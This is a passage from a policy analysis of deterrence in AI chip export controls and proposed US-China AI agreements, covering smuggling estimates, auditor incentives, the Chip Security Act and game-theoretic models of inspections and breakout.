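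At the IAPS rate, a million chips would require 840 visits a year, more than half the number of checks BIS now makes, and ten million would require 8,400. This is why IAPS wants private auditors, whose numbers could grow with the market. It estimates that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to supervise them.

More checks would help only if someone made sure inspectors did them properly. Salehi, a former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank, reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general found BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS accepted the recommendations. Some checks do work, such as the one ALX Solutions failed in Singapore.

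Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

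At a 50 percent margin, a 25 percent chance of detection falls between the two thresholds. For every $100 spent on chips, a firm facing the maximum fine would expect to lose $37.50 by smuggling, while a shell company would expect to gain $12.50. This is consistent with the many front companies in the court cases. But the 25 percent figure is an assumption, and it includes schemes that investigators uncovered only after the chips had gone. As Epoch AI notes, catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, so detecting smuggling is easier than stopping it.

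According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, while NVIDIA's records of Megaspeed's sites showed about 86,000. No court has found that the company smuggled the other 50,000, and some may have been in transit or elsewhere. If they were all missing, an inspector who asked to see five processors chosen at random from the import records would have had a 90 percent chance of picking at least one that the company could not produce.

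### Dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing NVIDIA chips to China. They allege that the men placed orders through a company in Southeast Asia, which had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes. According to the indictment, as summarised in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), the men filled a rented warehouse with non-working copies of the servers when Super Micro's auditors were due to check the company. The indictment also alleges that one auditor was away at entertainment paid for by the company instead of carrying out the audit, and that one of the accused sent him photographs and videos of the copies.

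Prosecutors also say surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to remove labels and attach serial-number stickers to the dummies. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that there were thousands of dummies.

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, had pleaded guilty. Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, and the third defendant was still at large in March. Super Micro, which the indictment does not name, says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

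Staging can lower the sensitivity of a visit, which the IAPS figures seem to assume is close to 100 percent. The table shows the effect at a site that expects three visits in six months. In the middle column, each visit has an independent chance of exposing the dummies. In the right-hand column, the auditors use the same method every time, so either all their visits expose the dummies or none does.

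| Chance that an auditor recognises dummies | Detection within six months, independent visits | Detection within six months, same method every time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 59% | 29% |
| 10% | 26% | 10% |

The right-hand column better fits a scheme like the alleged one, because an auditor who trusts stickers will trust them on every visit. If the auditor has a 30 percent chance of recognising dummies, even three visits in six months would not deter a shell company.

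Auditors could defeat this trick with little effort by choosing servers on arrival, switching them on and running a location check on each chip. Making dummies that pass this check would be much harder than moving a sticker.

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that operators can stage a video inspection more easily than a visit, for example with synthetic video. Location checks based on reply times reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where the alleged dummies stood. Avellar suggests using location checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A chip that doesn't respond for weeks after delivery would be one such sign.

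Whistleblowers can expose staging that inspectors miss. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025), researchers have recommended a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling. If a scheme needs five people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. Larger schemes need more people, so they are more likely to be reported.

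### Who pays the auditor

Under the IAPS plan, importers would hire their own auditors. An importer with something to hide would look for a lenient one, and an auditor who wanted repeat business might oblige.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment in which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a random half of the factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated the measurements for a random sample of the audits. In the second year, the auditors also earned more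 for accurate reports.

Under the old system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The IAPS plan includes some protection, since BIS would accredit auditors, approve their audit plans and penalise those who did not carry them out. But the published summary does not propose that BIS assign or pay the auditors, or that anyone repeat a share of their visits. Larger audit firms with a reputation to protect may resist pressure better, but they may not get the work. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found that compulsory audits mainly created demand from smaller companies with little reason to want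 an audit, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff met that demand.

The deterrence threshold applies to auditors too. A smuggler with 1,000 chips at $50,000 each and a 50 percent margin stands to gain $25 million, while an auditor earns about $3,000 for a visit. If the smuggler offers a $1 million bribe, and an auditing firm caught taking it would lose an accreditation worth $10 million, the firm's threshold is 1/11, or 9 percent. BIS could then deter the firm by repeating one visit in ten, if the repeat always exposed the fraud. For a $5 million bribe, BIS would have to repeat one in three. Assigning auditors at random shortly before each visit would make bribery harder, because the smuggler would not know whom to approach.

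Duflo and her colleagues also tested whether a regulator should choose which factories to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes an experiment with 960 Gujarat factories, half of which received extra inspections, mostly at random. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution barely fell, because the regulator reserved its heavy penalties for the worst polluters. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

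The extra inspections had little effect, as the threshold predicts when detection seldom leads to punishment. The advantage of discretion carries over less easily to chips, because a factory cannot quickly change the features that make it look suspicious, while a smuggler who learns what attracts inspectors can avoid it. Inspectors should therefore target features that are hard to fake. Morrison Foerster lists as warning signs buyers with no history in the business and sites without enough power or cooling for the chips they have ordered. Some visits should still be random, because otherwise a smuggler who knew their site looked normal would face no risk.

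### From missing chips to altered ones

The IAPS visits would detect far less tampering than diversion. Suppose an operator keeps all 10,000 chips at its declared site but has altered 100 of them to falsify their usage records. A count would not reveal the tampering. If an auditor closely examines ten chips on each visit and the site receives an average of 4.2 visits in six months, the chance of detection depends on how reliably the examination identifies an altered chip.

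| Violation at a site with 10,000 chips | Detection within six months |
|---|---|
| 100 missing chips, auditor counts all chips | 98.5% |
| 100 altered chips, sensitivity 100% | 33% |
| 100 altered chips, sensitivity 80% | 28% |
| 100 altered chips, sensitivity 30% | 12% |

These figures assume that tampering leaves lasting evidence and that the chance of missing it on one chip is independent of the others. At a sensitivity of 30 percent, the visits would not reach even the 14 percent that deters an established firm at a 50 percent margin, though examining 13 chips instead of ten would be just enough. The extra cost would be small if each examination took the ten minutes that CNAS allows for checking a mailed chip. If the examination required opening the chip in a laboratory, the extra cost would exceed the whole cost of the visit.

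The smuggler's thresholds also do not apply directly to tampering. The gain from falsifying a usage record has no market price. The maximum fine is a multiple of a transaction's value, and tampering at the declared site may not involve a transaction. A regulator could fix the second problem by setting a separate penalty for tampering.

Moving a governed chip to China would make its location check fail, so a smuggler would usually have to defeat the check or explain why the chip had stopped replying. The check would in effect inspect every chip, and inspectors could concentrate their visits on those that stopped replying.

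### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a requirement of this kind since May 2025. The *Chip Security Act* (2025) entry on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, shows that a House committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment.

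As of 4 December 2026, none of the three bills was law, because Congress had not yet passed the final defence package. Eastland reported that the bills had changed very little in the negotiations and that Congress had passed a defence package every year for half a century.

The most detailed recent text of the Chip Security Act is Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Act's sponsor offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. The final wording may differ. The amendment would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible safeguards, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue them. Commerce could choose among on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company, location checks and other mechanisms. It could vary them by region and by company according to the risk of diversion, so it could inspect shell companies more often than established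 firms.

Several provisions bear on deterrence:

- Breaking the rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, so the existing penalties would apply.
- Commerce could keep a register of exported chips with their locations and users, but would not have to. Without one, inspectors would have no list from which to draw a random sample.
- The rules "may" require companies to report evidence of tampering. The committee's version in March had made such reports compulsory.
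- Nothing in the section would direct Commerce to require off-switches or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. The first safeguards would therefore probably rely on software and firmware, where tampering is easiest to reverse.
- Commerce would have to assess within two years how easily operators could defeat the safeguards, and estimate what it would cost them to do so at scale. This could supply some of the figures that models of tampering lack.

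Rehman, who writes that she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. A fixed date would give an operator time to borrow chips or fill a warehouse with dummies. Commerce could still write surprise visits into its rules. Rehman also notes that the original bill would have required safeguards within 180 days, while the newer text allows a year. If the defence package becomes law in December 2026, the requirement may not take effect until December 2027.

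## 2025–2026: deterring states

A court can fine a firm or imprison a smuggler, but it can do neither to a nuclear-armed state. If such a state breaks an agreement on AI, the other parties can withhold trade or chips, or stop complying themselves. The state may also gain far more from cheating than a smuggler would, since a secret lead in AI could bring military or economic dominance. The deterrence condition is the same for states as for firms, but its terms are harder to estimate, and detecting a violation too late may be useless.

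### States that must stay hidden

The most optimistic argument comes from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya assumes two rival states with the best hacking abilities in the world, each working with all its companies, and suggests that a verification system may not need perfect security everywhere even against such opponents.

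Cankaya treats a state that wants to look compliant as a "covert adversary", a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until it succeeds, but a covert one has to avoid detection every time. Its rival can therefore add methods of detection until cheating is no longer worth the risk, and random sampling only has to catch one violation. Cankaya's condition for deterrence is essentially the deterrence threshold.

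The argument is strongest when cheating requires many separate acts. The table assumes that each act has the same independent chance of detection and that a 20 percent overall chance is enough to deter cheating.

| Separate acts needed | Overall detection if each act has a 1% chance | Chance per act needed for 20% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.22% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.022% |

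The same reasoning applies to chips that a state compromises in the factory, which would have no broken seals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices. If a state compromised 1,000 devices, testers would then have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of them.

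Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker who wants to copy a powerful model out of a protected system may have to compromise only one device. A state would then have to evade detection only once, and the inspector would lose the advantage of having many violations to detect.

### Deniable faults

Cankaya cautions that a technical mismatch does not reveal its cause. A record could fail a check because of cheating, a memory error caused by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the checking software. If a state can plausibly blame a malfunction, detection no longer leads reliably to a sanction. But a rival that treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

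An anomaly is weaker evidence of tampering when innocent anomalies are common. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has altered chips, and that an inspection would find an anomaly 20 percent of the time if the rival had altered them.

| Chance of an anomaly when the rival complies | Government's estimate that the rival cheated, after an anomaly |
|---|---|
| 5% | 31% |
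| 0.5% | 82% |

At 31 percent, few governments would abandon a treaty. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two states would also have to agree on a procedure that discloses more at each stage until it is clear whether the cause was a technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the design of this procedure open.

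Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could make some of its chips "go missing" and claim that they were lost in transit. If the chips needed a regularly renewed licence to run, other states could deny licences to the missing ones, which would make a false claim much less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate with an investigation as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove the reason for the refusal.

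### Rehearsed attacks

Cankaya also cautions that a state can practise in secret on replicas of the verification system and use only the attacks that prove reliable. If a state had to alter 100 chips and wanted to be 95 percent confident before going ahead that its overall chance of detection was below 20 percent, it would need about 1,340 rehearsals in a row without a detection. If each rehearsal used up a $30,000 chip, they would cost about $40 million in total, which a large state could easily afford.

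Rehearsal also makes missed detections less independent, since a state can use the same proven method on every chip. The inspector can respond by keeping some of its methods secret so that the state cannot rehearse against them.

Cankaya still thinks the attacker has the harder task. In the proposed system, devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips and send the rival state short digital fingerprints of it. The rival can later demand the data behind a random sample of fingerprints, which is then checked inside the data centre. An attacker who disabled the devices would also have to forge their output, because the rival would notice missing fingerprints. The attacker would have to defeat every layer of the system at once, on every attempt.

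The remaining weak point is physical access to the equipment, which Cankaya addresses with guards, cameras and randomly sampled inspections. Cankaya doubts that seals or other built-in protections will be enough against a highly capable state in the near future.

### Agreements without automatic enforcement

A covert adversary fears discovery because of its consequences. If a state could gain a decisive lead before its rival reacted, discovery would do it little harm. Aarne and Petrie examine this problem by comparing two kinds of agreement.

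In a verification agreement, chips report what they have done and each state decides how to react to a violation. In a ruleset agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden computations, and the rules change only when all or most of the parties sign an update. A state can leave a verification agreement overnight and immediately use all its chips for whatever the agreement had banned, but it can't suddenly abandon a ruleset agreement, because it can't rewrite the rules on its own chips.

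Aarne and Petrie say that verification without automatic enforcement would be unstable and dangerous if breaking the rules even briefly could bring a decisive advantage. But they doubt this is true now. If verification works almost in real time, a state would have to complete its decisive move within perhaps hours, and they do not currently find that very plausible.

They conclude that verification agreements are probably more stable, because if one side violates the agreement, the other can leave as soon as it detects the violation. In a ruleset agreement, a state that secretly learned to disable its chips' restrictions would gain more, because its rival would remain bound until it learned to do the same. Automatic enforcement can therefore increase the gain from tampering.

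Their reply depends on fast detection, which inspection visits cannot provide. If inspectors made two random visits a year and always recognised tampering, they would catch a one-month breakout only 15 percent of the time. A verification agreement needs remote monitoring as well as inspections to catch short violations.

### How much is winning worth?

Aarne and Petrie support their conclusion with a simple model of two rival powers. Each values the agreement at 1. Winning an AI race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race brings catastrophe with probability D, and the state that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability W, the agreement is stable when

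U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

With U at 1.5 and D at 10 percent, a state should keep the agreement as long as breaking it gives less than a 74 percent chance of winning.

To convert this into a detection probability, suppose that a state caught immediately has a 50 percent chance of winning the race that follows, and one that escapes detection has a 90 percent chance. Both figures are invented.

| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe in a race (D) | Highest chance of winning at which the agreement is stable | Detection probability needed |
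|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 86% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 44% | Impossible |

In the last row, even immediate detection doesn't deter a state, because it would rather take an even chance in an open race than keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is sensitive to U. They also note that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than have a catastrophe destroy everyone, and that accounting for this could make breaking the agreement somewhat more tempting.

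### Gan's game

The most detailed model of the problem is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. It models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. Gan built it partly to test Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause for five years while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres.

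In the game, one country is six months behind the other. The leader first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and then each chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. Paying in advance solves the problem Tsebelis identified, since neither country can save money later by monitoring less.

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and full strategic control a value of 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

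| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that secretly advances and escapes detection gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. If its rival detects the breakout in time and restarts its own programme, both countries are back in the race, and the cheat loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 compared with having complied. The deterrence threshold is therefore

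G / (G + S) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) = 32 percent.

A finding counts only if it arrives within the response window, the time the rival has before its response would no longer help. Gan assumes that findings arrive at a constant average rate of m per month, like the random inspections with no fixed schedule discussed earlier. With a window of w months, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to 0.7/2.2 gives

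m = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the detection rate m is 0.0319 per month. A secret programme would then run for 31 months on average before anyone found it. Even this weak monitoring deters, because the 32 percent chance of being caught early outweighs the gain.

### The threat to restart

The sanction in Gan's game works only if the other country would restart after discovering a breakout. It would, because restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. Restarting recovers the country's share of strategic control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 for the greater danger to the country's survival.

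The threat to restart is not credible if a race is too dangerous. With the other payoffs held fixed, a country would rather wait than restart once the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race exceeds 53 percent. Its rival, knowing this, could break out without fear of a restart, however good the monitoring was.

Gan's 40 percent is lower than the risk in his simulation of AI development, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When he uses the simulated risks in the game, the threat to restart is not credible for the first 6.1 months. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where a race ends in catastrophe 28 percent of the time, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that countries will pay for enough monitoring only in the first few days.

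Withholding chips is another possible sanction, but US export controls already block some chip sales to China. The US can threaten to end only the sales it still allows under licence, such as those of NVIDIA's H200, which is a weaker threat than it would be against a country with full access.

### What each country will pay

Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. A country accepts the agreement only if this reduction is less than its gain from cooperation, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so m must be below 0.0556. Over a 12-month window, that limits the probability of detection to less than 49 percent. The table compares this limit with the fixed probabilities that nuclear inspectors use as assurance standards.

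| Detection probability within 12 months | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Cost to each country | Gain left after paying (out of 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (IAEA "low") | 80% | 0.50 | 1.00, but does not deter |
| 32% (deterrence threshold) | 68% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 50% (IAEA "medium") | 50% | 1.56 | −0.06 |
| 90% (IAEA "high") | 10% | 5.18 | −3.68 |

The two countries would refuse to pay for a 50 percent standard because it would cost each of them slightly more than its gain from the agreement. A 90 percent standard would cost each more than three times its gain, and would be worth paying for only if the cost of monitoring fell by about 71 percent.

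At the threshold, a country that broke out would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement relies on both countries judging that a breakout isn't worth trying, and it offers little protection if one of them judges otherwise. If an unanswered breakout were worth 3.92 to one country instead of 3.2, with everything else unchanged, no amount of monitoring that both countries would pay for could deter that country. A government that wants protection against such mistakes needs cheaper monitoring, because the budget in Gan's game is too small to meet an assurance standard.

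### A window that shrinks

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped takes 12 months to catch up, so the leader's response window is 12 months. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress, 81 percent at first, comes from adopting what the leader has already discovered, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

The gap between the countries stays the same during a pause, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner. The table covers a 36-month pause, and its last column shows the chance of detection if the countries never increase monitoring beyond its initial level.

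| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost needed to deter | Payoff from cooperation after this cost | Detection probability at the initial level of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 32% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 24% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 17% |

A constant level of monitoring stops deterring cheating almost at once. If the countries increase monitoring to keep pace with the shrinking window, its cost uses up the whole gain from cooperation at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. After that, each country would do better in an open race, which has a payoff of 1.0, than in an agreement with enough monitoring to deter cheating.

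The date depends on the inputs.

| Change to Gan's assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
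| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The delay in restarting matters when a violation can be passed off as a fault. If the countries spend two months determining whether an anomaly is a fault or a violation, they lose two months of the response window, and the agreement fails at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. A shorter procedure would save time but make them more likely to end the agreement over a broken sensor.

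Rivals with equal computing power are the hardest case. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. That is too short a window to start an agreement unless monitoring becomes cheaper, and halving its cost would be enough.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan states that the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and he calls month 18.9 a boundary that holds for his inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more robust, since in every variation he tried that had a window, the window was shorter after 24 months than at the start.

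Gan assumes that the leader's window stays at 12 months, which makes the agreement last longer. But the leader would also gain from growing computing power if it broke out. When Gan lets the leader's window shrink too, and counts a breakout as decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement fails at month 12.4.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic loss. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore worth its assigned payoff of 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it immediately to harm the leader.

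All findings in the game are true and public. If each country instead runs a risk α during the year of a false finding that sends both back to the race, the threshold rises to (0.7 + 1.5α) / 2.2, as it would with any false alarm. The gain that offsets the burden of monitoring also shrinks. The agreement can still start with α at 5 percent, where the threshold is 35 percent, but not with α above about 16 percent.

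Racing remains an equilibrium of the game even when the agreement is possible. Two countries that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, and monitoring at the deterrence threshold gives them no reason to stop. Gan expects that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, but his game covers only a single round.

### From secret programmes to altered chips

In Gan's model, a country breaks out by running a secret research programme, and findings about it could come from any source, such as spies, defectors or inspectors. Inspections of governed chips would supply only some of these findings, because they cannot reveal a programme that runs on undeclared chips.

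The rate at which inspectors find altered chips is the number of visits to a site per month times the chance that a visit reveals the tampering. Suppose a state has 50 sites with 10,000 chips each and alters 100 chips at one of them. Inspectors examine 69 chips on every visit, and the evidence of tampering lasts. Since they do not know which site the state will choose, they have to visit all 50 at the same average rate. The table shows how many visits produce the rate of findings that Gan's agreement requires.

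| Sensitivity of the examination | Chance that a visit finds the tampering | Visits a year at the start | Visits a year at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 38 | 65 |
| 30% | 19% | 102 | 173 |

At the $3,000 per visit that IAPS's plan for export auditors implies, 173 visits a year would cost about $520,000. International inspections would cost more, but even at 100 times that price they would be a minor expense for a large state. If monitoring is burdensome enough to limit an agreement, as Gan assumes, the burden probably comes from searching for hidden programmes and from the risk that inspections would expose secrets.

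Tampering also takes time to yield anything. If a state needs two months to alter its chips one by one, and inspectors can find the first altered chips while it works on the rest, the response window is two months longer. In Gan's model, this would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to about month 26. A software flaw that let the state alter all its chips at once would remove this extra time.

### The security cost of being inspected

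Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security risk to the inspected state. He cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help the inspector's side in a conflict.

This cost can be added to Gan's game as a fixed loss for each country that lets inspectors in. After subtracting the cost of monitoring, the country starts with 0.64 left, about a quarter of what cooperation is worth, so it will refuse if it values the exposure at more than that. With a security loss of 0.3, the agreement would begin but end at about month 12.

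Data centres hold much that a rival would want to steal, including the models themselves, the code that trains them and customers' data. Cankaya accordingly assumes that the inspecting state will try to steal secrets just as the inspected state will try to cheat. The proposed safeguards are strict:

- Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Only fingerprints of it and results in an agreed format do.
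- The operator receives a copy of everything the monitoring devices send out.
- Sensors installed by the inspecting state send it nothing except an alarm.
- Inspectors work in teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

Checking chips for tampering exposes fewer secrets than checking what they compute. An inspector who examines an enclosure learns whether somebody opened it, but nothing about the model the chip was training. Sampling still requires a full list of chips and their locations, which a rival could use to estimate a country's AI capacity or plan an attack on it. A laboratory examination would also require the operator to erase a chip's memory and hand over the chip.

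States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. For thirteen years they watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's factory without seeing everything inside. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre, however, would not see a chip that the operator altered inside.

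### Who inspects and who accuses

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with many members, international organisations did the inspecting almost half the time.

An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably rely on American and Chinese inspectors. This weakens Gan's assumption that findings are public and truthful. Each side could dismiss an accusation as politically motivated, and a third country would have trouble judging who was right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate, partly because its conclusions would be harder to dismiss. They add that institutional inspectors have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors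 sent by the parties.

Staffing such an inspectorate would be difficult. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Judging whether a training run breaks the rules might require such engineers, though examining seals and serial numbers does not.

The need to accuse a powerful state is another obstacle. Some treaties let a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have historically not used this right against violators backed by a great power. They propose that anomalies in monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

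An automatic trigger raises the chance of detection, but a government still has to impose the sanction. If other states punished a protected violator only one time in four, Gan's threshold of 32 percent would rise to 127 percent, so even certain detection would not deter it.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had begun to discuss AI risks by late 2026, but not inspections. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of these plans, and neither provides for inspecting chips or data centres.

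In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Such a promise would be very hard to verify by inspecting chips, which don't show whether a person approved the result.

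Chips remain a source of conflict between the US and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

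The incident channel is the part of these arrangements closest to what an inspection agreement would need. A state could use it to report a failed sensor or a batch of cracked seals before its rival's inspectors found them, and to explain an anomaly while there was still time to investigate. As announced, the channel covers AI incidents in general, and the two governments have not said whether these include suspected violations.
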